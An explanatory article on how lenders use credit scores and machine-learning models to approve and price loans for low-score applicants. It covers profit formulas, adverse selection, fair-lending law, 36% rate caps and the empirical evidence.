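# Algorithmic lending to applicants with low credit scores: profit, fair-lending law and the evidence

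## What a credit score measures and how a loan is approved

Algorithmic lending is the use of statistical models to decide which applicants get a loan and how much interest they pay. Lenders have done this for decades, mostly by applying simple formulas to credit files. Some now use machine learning, a family of more flexible methods for finding patterns in the records of past loans, and approve people they would have rejected using the older formulas. Many of those people have low credit scores. A credit score is a number computed from a person's credit file that ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their debts.

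In a hypothetical case, an applicant with a credit score of 590 asks for $5,000 over three years. A bank with a minimum score of 660 rejects her. An online lender uses a model to estimate her chance of default from the same credit file and her recent bank transactions. Default means failure to repay as agreed, usually counted from a set number of days overdue. The estimate is 15%, and the lender offers her the loan at 30% a year. The offer could make business sense and still be unlawful, and even a lawful loan could leave her worse off.

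The online lender could profit from her in two ways. She may be a better risk than her score suggests, in which case the lender has found a customer the bank missed and relies on her repaying to make money. Or the loan may be profitable even if she defaults, because interest, fees and whatever the lender can collect afterwards more than cover what it lent.

Two federal statutes restrict how a lender may choose among applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in all kinds of credit on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and national origin. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing and home loans. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means an unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a facially neutral rule, whatever the lender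 intended. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the case law as holding that both statutes forbid disparate treatment and disparate impact. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, stated in a final rule of April 22, 2026 that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

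### What goes into a score

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep credit files on most American adults. Lenders send these companies the balance, limit and payment record of each account, and a scoring company turns the file into a number. The best-known scoring company is FICO, formerly Fair Isaac Corporation, which launched its score in 1989. FICO scores generally run from 300 to 850, and a higher score indicates lower risk. The company says 90% of the top US lenders use them. Its main rival is VantageScore.

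The exact formulas are trade secrets, but *FAQs About FICO Scores in the U.S.* (FICO, 2026) gives rough weights. Payment history counts for about 35% of the score, and a recent missed payment can lower the score more than several old ones. Amounts owed count for about 30%, including how much of their card limits people are using. The length of the credit history counts for 15%, and recent applications for new credit and the mix of account types count for 10% each. These weights are averages, and the importance of any one item depends on the rest of the credit file.

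A FICO score is not based on race, sex, age, marital status, income, employment, savings or address. Two people with identical credit files get the same score even if one earns five times as much. Most people have several scores, because FICO sells different versions, including one for car loans, and the three companies' files on the same person differ.

### Who counts as having a low score

Lenders sort scores into bands and usually call the lower ones "subprime", but they disagree on the cutoff. FICO rates scores from "Poor" to "Exceptional" and avoids the word "subprime". The CFPB's *Borrower risk profiles*, a set of charts of lending by score, uses five levels, while a CFPB study of car loans uses four, with different cutoffs.

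| Scheme | Bands, from the lowest scores up |
|---|---|
| FICO ratings | Poor 300–579; Fair 580–669; Good 670–739; Very Good 740–799; Exceptional 800–850 |
| CFPB lending charts | Deep subprime below 580; subprime 580–619; near-prime 620–659; prime 660–719; super-prime 720 and above |
| CFPB car-loan study | Deep subprime below 540; subprime 540–619; nonprime 620–679; prime above that |

A borrower with a score of 560 is deep subprime in one CFPB publication and subprime in another. Low-score applicants are those a source classes as subprime, so their number depends on the source's cut-off and the scoring company. In April 2026, about 18% of people with a score were below 600, according to the fall *Score Credit Insights* report (FICO, 2026). The average score was 714 and the median 744. Fortune (2025) set the cut-off at 660, which makes about 25% of the US population subprime. Experian's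 *What Does Subprime Mean?* gives 18.7% by VantageScore for July 2025 but 29.1% by FICO score for March 2025, and attributes part of the gap to FICO's wider subprime range.

Some people with low credit scores still get loans. According to FICO, 21.4% of new personal loans in April 2026 went to people scoring below 600, down from 29.9% in April 2019.

### Why a score does not predict one loan

Conventional credit scores rank people by how likely they are to fall 90 or more days behind on any debt within the next eight quarters, according to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024). In the paper's sample of a million US households' credit files, mostly from the decade after 2006, 68% of deep subprime borrowers defaulted in this sense, as did 44% of subprime and 22% of near-prime borrowers. Default rates were much higher in the lower score groups, but more than half of the subprime borrowers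 did not default, and a lender could not have identified them from their scores alone.

A credit score ranks people by their risk of falling behind on any debt, while a lender wants to know the risk on its own loan. The two can differ because people who run short of money choose which bills to pay. Among consumers with both a personal loan and a credit card, FICO found that 11.0% went 90 days or more overdue on the loan between 2024 and 2026, while 21.2% did so on the card, even though these were the same people with the same scores. The score also does not account for the size or interest rate of the new loan, although a payment of $60 a month is easier to keep up than one of $400.

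A credit score ranks applicants by risk, but a given rank does not correspond to a fixed probability of default. In a recession, everyone's risk can rise while the order stays the same. A lender that wants to set a price therefore has to use its own records to turn the ranking into a predicted chance of default. It also has to check that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that 10% of people given a predicted risk of 10% do default. Even a well-calibrated probability does not measure how much the lender loses, because a borrower who stops paying in the second month costs far more than one who stops in the thirtieth.

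### Thin files and missing scores

Some applicants have no credit score. FICO can score only people who have at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimated that 2.7% of US adults, or 7.0 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record but no score, 5.9% because the record had no recent activity and 3.9% because it held too little payment history. The remaining 87.5% had a score.

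These numbers replace an older, widely quoted estimate. In 2015 the CFPB reported that 26 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The correct figure was 13.5 million, because the original data had omitted people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people reclassified by the correction had records that didn't produce a score.

A thin file is a wider category, covering any credit file with no more than two accounts, whether or not it yields a score. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, combine an Equifax estimate for 2022 with the CFPB's count for 2020 to estimate that about 69 million adults, or 26.6%, have a thin file or none. This group only partly overlaps with low-score applicants. According to FICO, roughly a quarter of consumers scoring between 680 and 739, well above any subprime cutoff, have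 few accounts or a short history. A low score usually reflects missed payments or other trouble on record, whereas a thin file gives the lender little evidence of whether the applicant is a good or poor risk.

### Scorecards, machine learning and alternative data

Lenders have traditionally used scorecards to predict risk from an applicant's file. A scorecard is usually based on a logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the odds of default. A card balance close to its limit therefore lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the file. Lenders make this less rigid by building separate scorecards for a few customer groups, such as people with a past default, but the weights are still fixed within each group.

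Machine-learning models don't have that restriction. A common type, gradient-boosted decision trees, combines many small trees of yes-or-no splits, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Because one split can depend on the one before it, the model can capture interactions between inputs. For example, a nearly full credit card may be a sign of trouble for someone who opened four accounts this spring but mean very little for someone who has carried the same balance for ten years. These models can also handle far more inputs. Albanesi and Vamossy used 79, all from credit files, and Coots and colleagues report that online lenders' models often use thousands.

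Some of the extra inputs come from outside the credit file, and lenders call these alternative data. The most widely discussed kind is cash-flow data: the deposits, payments and balances in an applicant's bank account, which the lender reads with the applicant's permission. These data show take-home income, savings and regular expenses, none of which a credit score includes. Lenders have also used education and employment history. A degree is less direct evidence than cash-flow data of whether an applicant can afford the payments, and it raises a legal concern because it may act as a proxy. A proxy is a permitted input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated.

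Zhao and Cochran tested how much each change adds by building models with and without bank data, using both logistic regression and machine learning. They used the linked credit and bank records of consumers who opened new accounts in 2018 and 2019. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression on credit-file data scored 0.865. Adding bank data raised this to 0.868, switching to machine learning raised it to 0.883, and doing both raised it to 0.885. In this sample, changing the method improved accuracy more than adding bank data did. The sample probably understates how much bank data can help, because everyone in it already had a loan and few had a thin credit file or no file, the groups for whom bank data adds the most information.

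FICO reports that adding bank data through its own cash-flow product, UltraFICO, would raise the scores of about 79% of people who have a favorable bank history and a serious delinquency, public record or collection on file. Because this group includes only people with a favorable bank history, the figure does not show how low-score applicants in general would fare.

### One application, step by step

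The applicant with a score of 590 fills in an online form, authorizes the lender to pull her credit file and links her bank account. The lender's software checks her identity and converts the records into inputs for the model. These include the months since her last missed payment, the share of her card limits in use and her average balance in the days before payday, but not her race or sex.

The lender next estimates the share of the loan it expects to lose. Coots and colleagues describe this calculation in their study of a US online platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans with no human involvement. For each month of the loan, the lender takes the principal that would still be owed, subtracts what it expects to collect after a default, and multiplies the result by the probability of default in that month. It then adds up the months and divides by the amount lent. Suppose,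 for simplicity, that the applicant's 15% risk of default all falls at the end of the first year. On a three-year loan of $5,000 at 30%, she would then owe about $3,800. If the lender could still collect $500 of it, it would lose $3,300. Its expected loss is 15% of $3,300, which is $495, or about 10% of the loan.

The lender then accepts or rejects her and sets a price. The platform in the study has a target return for each loan, which rises with the expected loss, so riskier borrowers have to cover their own likely losses and pay a premium on top. Such a lender rejects an applicant when her predicted loss exceeds its limit, or when no rate it may legally charge would reach the target. If it rejects her, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to tell her the principal reasons. A lender using a scorecard can read off which items lost her the most points, but finding the reasons takes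 further analysis when a model has hundreds of interacting inputs. This analysis is one of the compliance costs to which Zhao and Cochran attribute the slow spread of machine learning among smaller lenders.

After making a loan, the lender compares predictions with repayments and adjusts. A model fitted to good years can quickly become inaccurate when conditions change, and US regulators expect banks to test for this. The adjustment can be automatic. Upstart's models make loan decisions for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In the third quarter of 2025, the company approved fewer people and charged higher rates after its models detected a change in economic conditions, according to Barchart's report on its earnings call.

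Upstart is also the clearest example of how far automation has gone. In February 2026 the company stated that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* reports a volume of 558,000 loans worth $4.2 billion in one quarter of 2026. Upstart is not typical, though. Zhao and Cochran date the spread of automated underwriting, the decision whether to lend and on what terms, to the 1970s and 1980s, but they find machine learning and cash-flow data mainly at large banks and online lenders. According to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*, its business grows when its models get better at "separating and calibrating risk", because it can then approve more customers.

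## When a loan to a risky applicant is profitable

The profit on loans to risky applicants depends on how many of them default, how much interest the others pay, how much the lender collects from the defaulters, and what the lending costs. The simplest case is a one-dollar loan that the borrower must repay with interest in a single payment after a year. Let p be the probability of default and r the interest rate. Let c be the lender's costs per dollar lent, including staff, software, advertising and interest on its own borrowing. Let R be the recovery, which is the amount the lender collects per dollar lent on a loan that defaults, including anything the borrower paid before defaulting and the proceeds from selling any collateral, such as a car.

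With probability 1 − p the lender gets back 1 + r, and with probability p it gets only R. Either way it has spent 1 + c. Its expected profit per dollar is therefore

(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR − (1 + c).

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even default rate, the probability of default at which the loan earns the lender exactly nothing:

break-even default rate = (r − c) / (1 + r − R).

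The numerator is the profit on a loan that the borrower repays. The denominator is how much less the lender collects when a borrower defaults. For a lender with costs of 8%, the formula gives these results:

| Interest rate | Recovery | Break-even default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 24.4% |
| 15% | 40% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 90% | 55% |
| 30% | 108% | 100% |

Halving the interest rate cuts the break-even default rate by more than half, because the lender earns less interest but still has 8 cents of costs. Raising recovery from 40% to 90% more than doubles the break-even rate. In the last row, R equals 1 + c, so the lender recovers everything it spent on a defaulted loan and breaks even on a borrower who is certain to default. If recovery is any higher, it profits from lending to that borrower.

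A lender can recover more than 100% of the amount it lent, even on a loan that defaults, when the borrower pays in installments. The applicant with a score of 590 was offered $5,000 over three years at 30%, with payments of about $212 a month. If she defaults after paying for 30 months, she has already paid $6,368, or 27% more than she borrowed. The lender has made money on her unless its costs over those 30 months exceed $1,368.

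Lenders with installment loans must therefore calculate profit month by month, as they do expected losses. Jansen, Shams and Nguyen do this for car loans in *Rise of the Machines*. For each month in which the borrower could default, they add the payments made before then to the recovery and multiply the sum by the probability of default in that month. They total these results, add the full set of payments multiplied by the probability that the borrower never defaults, and subtract the initial investment. All amounts are present values, so later payments count for less.

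Among the roughly 19,000 loans in their data that had reached the end of their original term, 31.5% had defaulted. The average interest rate was about 19%, and the loans still earned 27.6% of the sum invested. With costs of 8% and recovery of 40%, the break-even default rate under the one-year formula would be about 14%, so a default rate of 31.5% would mean a heavy loss. The loans did better partly because they earned interest for years, and partly because defaults were rare at first and most likely about two years in, after the borrower had paid a good deal. However, the 27.6% is a return over the whole life of the loan, not an annual one, and the calculation has no separate term for running costs.

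### Profit from better sorting

Suppose 1,000 low-score applicants each want to borrow $1,000, and on average 30% of them will default. If a lender charged 30% interest, had costs of 8% of the amount lent and recovered 40% of the principal on defaulted loans, it would lose $50 a loan, or $50,000 in all. A lender that knows only their credit scores should reject all of them.

Now suppose a better model splits the same people into 500 with a 15% risk of default and 500 with a 45% risk. Lending to the safer half earns $85 a loan, or $42,500 in total, while lending to the other half would lose $185 a loan. The lender can now make a profit in a market it would have lost money on, without changing its price, and 500 people get loans that it would have denied them based on the score alone.

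A split that wide is realistic. *Credit Scores* found that, among people whom a conventional score classed as subprime, 17% of those its machine-learning model rated near-prime defaulted, compared with 48% of those the model also rated subprime. However, these rates count defaults on any debt, not just on one lender's loan.

Sorting borrowers by risk is also useful after the decision to lend. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that profits rose by roughly $1,000 a loan. The company gained about as much from offering larger or otherwise more generous loans to safer borrowers as it did from screening out high-risk ones.

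Chile did something like the reverse when a law passed in February 2012 led to the deletion of default records from the information lenders could see. According to *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, people whose defaults were deleted borrowed more, but borrowing by people without defaults fell by a larger amount, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The losses fell on lower-income people with good records who otherwise looked like defaulters. They would be the 500 safer applicants in the example above if the lender lost its model.

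However, good screening is expensive, and much of the cost is fixed. Yannelis and Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*, argue that competition can therefore raise the price of loans instead of lowering it. When many lenders share a subprime market, each has fewer loans over which to spread the cost of screening, so each invests less in it. All of them then face a riskier pool of borrowers and may charge more. The paper reports evidence for this pattern in US car loans.

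### Profit from better terms

The lender can also change the terms without sorting the 1,000 applicants. If 30% of them default, it needs an interest rate of about 37% to break even, and at a 40% interest rate it earns $20 a loan. Or it can keep the interest rate at 30% and ask for collateral. If this raises recovery on defaulted loans from 40% to 70%, the lender earns $40 a loan.

Fees have a similar effect. If the lender deducts a $50 fee from the loan upfront, it pays out $950 and is still owed $1,300 at the end of the year. The fee alone turns the loss of $50 a loan into a profit of $4.

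In car finance, the dealer often makes the loan and then sells it to a finance company, which can insist on paying less than the face value. If the company pays $900 for the $1,000 loan, both r and R rise, because the company receives the same payments on a smaller outlay. The average profit is then $58 a loan, and the break-even default rate rises from 24.4% to 36.4%.

None of these changes makes anyone in the pool more likely to repay. The extra profit comes from the borrowers, from their collateral, or from the dealer, who may recover the discount by charging more for the car. A lender can combine more profitable terms with better sorting of applicants, and its accounts may not show how much each added to profit.

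### Why lenders cannot simply charge more

In practice, the interest rate affects the probability of default. The formula leaves this out by treating p as fixed, which implies that a high enough rate would make any loan profitable. The classic account, *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981), describes two effects.

Raising the interest rate leads to adverse selection, in which the safer borrowers drop out. People who doubt that they will repay in full care less about the rate than people who expect to. Stiglitz (2000) points out that Adam Smith had already noticed the best borrowers dropping out as rates rose.

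Suppose the lender cannot tell the 500 applicants with a 15% risk of default from the 500 with a 45% risk, and the safer applicants won't borrow at interest rates above 40%. At 40%, everyone accepts and the lender earns an average of $20 per loan. At 41%, the safer half leaves and the lender loses an average of about $125 on each remaining loan. To break even on those loans, it would have to charge about 64%, and some of the remaining applicants would presumably refuse or default because of the higher rate.

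The other effect is that the terms of a loan change what borrowers do. Stiglitz and Weiss call this the incentive effect, and it is now usually called moral hazard. Their borrowers are businesses choosing between projects. A business keeps whatever a project earns beyond the debt but loses no more than its collateral if the project fails. It therefore gains more from the riskier of two projects with the same average return, while the bank does better with the safer one. A higher interest rate reduces what the business keeps when a project succeeds, which pushes it toward projects that succeed less often but pay more when they do.

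A larger payment on a personal loan is harder to meet and gives the borrower less reason to keep trying to repay. Most personal-loan borrowers aren't choosing between projects, so these effects are the closest equivalent to that choice. Economists often count both as moral hazard, although a borrower who has run out of money has little choice about missing a payment.

Because of these two effects, the lender's return rises with the interest rate only up to a point, which Stiglitz and Weiss call the "bank-optimal" rate, and may then fall. A lender charging that rate will turn away an applicant who offers to pay more, because it takes the offer as a sign of risk. Some people therefore cannot get a loan at any interest rate, even where no law caps it.

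The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from lenders that set rates at random. *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) uses an experiment at a large Chinese online lender in early 2018. The lender offered about 5,500 approved applicants its standard terms and another 5,500 a roughly 40% reduction in borrowing costs. The results imply that raising the rate by 10 percentage points reduced the share of applicants who accepted by 4.3 points and raised charge-offs, the amounts a lender writes off as uncollectable, by about one point.

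On average, the lender seems to have gained much more from the extra interest than it lost to the extra defaults, and rates were probably still below the point where raising them further would reduce the return on each loan. But charge-offs rose considerably more with the interest rate among applicants with low credit scores, so a lender that serves them would reach that point at a lower rate.

The Chinese experiment could not separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because the rate that attracted the borrowers was also the rate they paid. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports an experiment that could, using 58,000 mail offers to former clients of a South African lender. Each letter offered a randomly chosen rate, and clients who accepted then learned their actual rate, which was also random. Comparing people who accepted different offers but paid the same rate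 isolates the effect of selection, while comparing people who accepted the same offer but paid different rates isolates the effect of the rate itself. The experiment produced strong evidence of moral hazard, which accounted for perhaps 13% to 21% of defaults, and weaker evidence of selection.

The size of a loan matters as well as its price. *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending* (Adams, Einav and Levin, 2007) found that default rates on subprime car loans rose significantly with the amount borrowed, and that the riskiest customers wanted the largest loans. More than half of the loans defaulted, most of them within the first year, according to *Why Subprime Auto Loans Default*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The lender limited the size of loans and set terms according to each customer's risk, which greatly reduced adverse selection. This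 is another reason why sorting applicants and pricing loans are hard to separate in practice.

### Interest-rate caps

Many US states also limit what lenders may charge, most often to 36% a year. The 36% figure dates from the early twentieth century, when the Russell Sage Foundation thought existing limits were too low and proposed a model law allowing 3.5% a month. Thirty-four states then raised their caps to between 36% and 42% a year. Congress capped the rate on loans to military personnel at 36% in 2007, and in June 2026 it was considering a bill to extend that cap to all borrowers, according to *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

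A cap on the interest rate, r, also limits the risk a lender can accept. With a 36% cap, costs of 8% and recovery of 40%, the break-even default rate is about 29%. A lender would have to reject riskier applicants or make the loan profitable in another way, such as by requiring collateral.

Small loans are the hardest to make profitable, because much of the cost of making a loan is the same whatever its size. Suppose each loan costs $100 to set up and run, plus 5% of the amount lent to fund it. On a $3,000 loan, costs come to about 8% of the loan, and a lender charging 36% can break even with up to 29% of borrowers defaulting. On a $500 loan, costs are 25%, and the lender can break even with only about 11% defaulting. *Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) cites an estimate that a 36% loan has to be about $2,900 for the lender to break even.

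Supporters of caps reply that some lenders charge far more than they need to cover their costs. A borrower with a 20% risk of default might pay 60% because she knows of no other lender. With the same costs of 8% and recovery of 40%, the lender earns $280 on a $1,000 loan. Under a 36% cap it would still earn $88, so it would have reason to keep lending to her, and she would owe $240 less in interest. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), an advocacy group, argues that high-cost loans do more harm than good. It estimates that Arkansas residents save about $77.5 million a year in payday-loan fees under the state's 17% cap.

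The central question is how many high-cost borrowers resemble this one, and how many are too risky or borrow too little to be profitable at 36%. Much of the recent evidence comes from Illinois, where a 36% cap, including fees, took effect in March 2021. Banks and credit unions were exempt. Bolen and colleagues compared unsecured installment loans there with those in neighboring Missouri, which had no cap, from two quarters before the change to two quarters after. They estimate that the cap reduced the number of loans to subprime borrowers (those with a VantageScore below 600) by 38%. The average size of the remaining subprime loans rose by 35%, as one would expect if small loans had become unprofitable. Loans to borrowers scoring 650 or more increased by 16%.

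Banks and credit unions did little to fill the gap: together they made only 571 more subprime loans than before, while other lenders made 20,797 fewer. The study covers a short, unusual period during the pandemic. Its data came from lenders' trade associations, although its authors say they had complete control of the research.

Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Less for You, More for Me*. They followed nearly four million households in Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which all adopted 36% caps between 2016 and 2022, and in seven states that did not. They looked mainly at the tenth of borrowers with the lowest scores, whose median score was about 518. After the caps, these borrowers' debts other than mortgages and student loans fell by about 15% relative to other borrowers (the paper's introduction gives 16.9%). They also had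 about 20% fewer credit accounts. The share behind on a debt did not change.

Somewhat safer borrowers gained, with debt rising by about 9% in the third tenth of the score range and 11% in the fourth, and no increase in delinquency. Under the standard theory, this should not happen, because a lender that could profit from these people at 36% would already have been lending to them. Liberty Street Economics suggests that some lenders had limited capital, had put it where returns were highest, and moved it to borrowers they could still serve profitably when the cap removed those returns. Total borrowing in the three states fell by less than 1%.

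The results are less consistent for individual states. Debt among the riskiest borrowers fell significantly in Illinois and North Dakota but not in South Dakota, and no state on its own showed the shift toward safer borrowers, perhaps because the samples were too small. Loans from the capped lenders are also unlikely to explain the whole fall in debt. Five quarters after the caps, the riskiest borrowers' average debt had fallen by around $2,000, but before the Illinois cap, the average subprime installment loan from a lender other than a bank or credit union was only $1,940, and many people in the riskiest tenth would not have had one.

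*The PLPA is Still Working* (Adams, Cowan and Miller, 2026) makes the case for the Illinois law. It was published by the Woodstock Institute, whose staff helped draft the law. Payday lending by licensed lenders has disappeared from the state, and the report estimates that consumers save $663.9 million a year. That figure is the average annual amount that borrowers paid in interest and fees on high-cost loans from 2015 to 2019, and it doesn't subtract the cost of whatever people used instead.

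The report also describes consumer lending as robust, at $1.47 billion in 2024 compared with $1.01 billion in 2019, though it acknowledges that the state's database covers different kinds of loans in the two years. Even totals for the same kinds of loans would not show who lost access, because lending to safer borrowers could have replaced lending to riskier ones.

Some borrowers still pay more than the cap. Federal law lets a bank lend in other states at the rates its home state allows, and Utah sets no limit. The Woodstock report reproduces a November 2023 contract in which an Illinois woman borrowed $1,800 at 159.51% through OppFi, a Chicago-based lender that works with a Utah bank. The institute argues that such loans break the Illinois law's ban on evasion.

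There is fairly strong evidence that 36% rate caps reduce lending to the riskiest borrowers, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Much less is known about payday loans, because lenders often do not report them to the credit bureaus that supplied both studies' data.

### Predicting default and predicting profit

Most credit models predict whether a borrower will default. A lender can instead train a model to predict how much money a loan will make, which is called profit scoring. If every loan had the same interest rate, recovery and costs, both kinds of model would rank applicants in the same order, because expected profit would fall as the risk of default rose. The lender could then set a minimum probability of repayment and accept everyone above it, as *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) does in its profit calculation.

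Ranking applicants by default risk and ranking them by expected profit can give different results when loan terms or recoveries differ. Consider two people who each want to borrow $1,000 for a year from a lender with costs of 8%. Applicant A has a 10% risk of default and no collateral, so the lender would recover 40% of the principal if she defaulted. She has another offer at 18% interest and will not pay more. Applicant B has a 25% risk of default, will accept 30% interest, and can put up a car that raises recovery to 80%. A model that predicts default ranks A first, but a model that predicts profit ranks B first, because the lender expects to earn $22 from A and $95 from B.

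Actual loans show the same divergence. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) compared the two approaches on loans that individual investors fund through an online platform. Returns varied much more among defaulted loans than among the rest, and some defaulted loans earned more than some that did not default. The paper concludes that neither kind of model can replace the other and that investors should combine them.

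The result also depends on how the lender measures profit. If the borrower with the $5,000 loan pays it off after two months, the lender collects about $248 in interest. If she defaults after 30 payments, it has collected $1,368 more than it lent. The default earns more dollars, but the early repayment earns a higher annual return before costs, 30% compared with about 20%. Borrowers paid off 55% of the matured car loans in Jansen and colleagues' data ahead of schedule. A lender that can quickly lend the money again will care more about the annual return, while one that spends heavily to find each customer may care more about the dollars earned on each loan.

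Profit is also harder to predict from past loans than default is. A loan's profit is unknown until the loan ends, so Jansen and colleagues estimated it for loans still running, using predictions of future defaults, recoveries and payments. Past profits also depend on the terms borrowers received, so a model trained on those profits may be inaccurate if the lender changes its prices.

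## Finding people who will repay among those with low scores

A lender can profit from sorting low-score applicants more accurately only if credit scores are inaccurate for many of them and another method can identify which ones. Several studies support the view that both conditions hold. But most cover years when the economy was stable, and none has direct evidence of whether rejected applicants would have repaid the loans they asked for.

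### How often credit scores misjudge people

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model. They trained the model on credit files from one quarter, tested it on files from two years later, and repeated this for each quarter from 2006 to mid-2016. They then ranked everyone by credit score and again by the model's predicted risk. In each ranking, they classed the riskiest 6% as deep subprime, the next 20% as subprime and the next 14% as near-prime. On the credit score's scale, subprime ran from 500 to 600 and near-prime from 601 to 660.

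The credit score and the model put 41% of people in different bands. The paper describes these people as misclassified by the score. They made up 47% of subprime borrowers, 70% of near-prime borrowers and 26% of the top band. These figures measure disagreement with the model, which could also be wrong. Disagreement will also tend to be higher in a narrow band such as near-prime, because a small change in rank can move someone out of it.

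What the borrowers did next is better evidence. This is how the model divided the people whom the score had rated subprime:

| Band chosen by the model | Share of subprime borrowers | Share of these who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | 15% | 92% |
| Subprime | 53% | 48% |
| Near-prime | 22% | 17% |
| Prime or better | 10% | 8% |

Of every 100 subprime borrowers, 56 did not default. The model moved about 33 of the 100 into safer bands, and 28 of those 33 did not default, so it found about half of the good payers. The other half stayed in the two riskiest bands, along with 39 people who defaulted.

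The score also rated some borrowers too highly. The model moved 30% of near-prime borrowers up and 40% down. Of those it moved down to subprime, 35% defaulted, compared with 7% of those it moved up to prime. A lender that switched to the model would accept some people it now rejects and reject some it now accepts.

The model improved on the score most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, for whom the score was least accurate. Albanesi and Vamossy think this is because the score penalizes people who are new to credit. The length of a person's credit history and recent applications together account for 25% of the variation in scores, but only 13% of the variation in the model's rankings. The model relies more on how much people owe.

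Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) also found that a standard score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Blattner and Nelson attribute this more to the data than to the formula, and argue that a more sophisticated model would do little to help these applicants. If they are right, lenders need new information about these people, not just better analysis of the same credit files. Albanesi and Vamossy's results, however, suggest that better analysis can help a good deal.

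The main weakness of *Credit Scores* is that it observes defaults only on debts people actually had. Lenders had already limited how much subprime borrowers could owe. After adjusting for age, 38% of subprime borrowers had a credit card, compared with 80% of prime borrowers. Some of the people the model rated as safe might have defaulted if lenders had offered them as much credit as prime borrowers get.

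### Upstart's low-score borrowers

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) used Upstart's records to compare the lender's decisions on personal loans, which relied on its own model's predictions, with those a "traditional model" would have made about the same people. Upstart's model was a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and its inputs included education and employment history. The traditional model was a logistic regression without those inputs.

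The traditional model is a counterfactual that no bank actually used to reject these people. Upstart developed it in coordination with the CFPB and also supplied the data. One of the three authors works at Upstart, although the paper says the agreement with the company protected the authors' independence. According to an earlier version of the paper by Di Maggio and colleagues, the CFPB had compared Upstart's approvals and interest rates with those of a traditional model when it reviewed the company's lending.

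According to the paper, the traditional model would have rejected 70% of the Upstart borrowers with scores below 640 and about 25% of those below 660. Both figures can be right only if most of the borrowers below 660 had scores of 640 or more, so the 70% probably describes a fairly small group. A simpler model from a large bank would have rejected everyone below 660, a common minimum score at large banks. How much Upstart widened access therefore depends heavily on which lender it is compared with.

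Among Upstart's borrowers with credit scores below 700, the default rate did not vary with the score, but it rose steadily with the risk predicted by Upstart's model. The lack of a relationship with the score may partly reflect how Upstart chose its borrowers. If it accepted people with very low scores only when something else in the application was reassuring, they would default no more often than others, even if the score helped predict default among applicants generally. However, the paper reports similar results for rejected applicants, based on their later credit records.

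Loans to low-score borrowers earned Upstart no less than its other loans, even though the traditional model would have charged these borrowers more. Those who gained most had short credit histories, advanced degrees or salaried jobs. People whom only the traditional model would have accepted tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have a college degree.

Di Maggio and colleagues added Upstart's extra inputs to the traditional logistic regression to separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The inputs accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain in accuracy, and they attribute the remaining third to the more sophisticated model. Zhao and Cochran, in contrast, found that machine learning added more than bank data did. Since the two studies used different extra data and different borrowers, neither split is likely to hold for lenders in general.

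Borrowers seem to have done better after getting the loans. Low-score applicants whom Upstart funded were 2.8% less likely to default on their credit cards than similar applicants it had turned down. (This is probably 2.8 percentage points, since the paper compares it with an average delinquency rate of 14%.) Their credit scores rose within a year, and more of them bought a first home.

Upstart may have funded people who were going to do better anyway, so the paper also looks at two rules under which Upstart automatically rejected anyone whose debt-to-income ratio was above 50% or who had filed for bankruptcy in the past 36 months. Applicants who narrowly passed these rules also did better than those who narrowly failed. This is stronger evidence, but it applies only to people near the limits.

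### Applicants whose repayment nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyzes 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. Of the loans, 8,644 defaulted. From the repayment records alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if every one would have defaulted.

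These missing outcomes also affect the lender's next model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which the lender scores applicants, accepts those above a cutoff, and observes repayment only for them. If the lender trains the next model on these borrowers alone, the people with low credit scores in the data will be the unusual ones who had something else in their favor, so the model may be too optimistic about others with low scores. If the old model wrongly rejected a whole group, the lender will have no repayment data from that group to correct the mistake.

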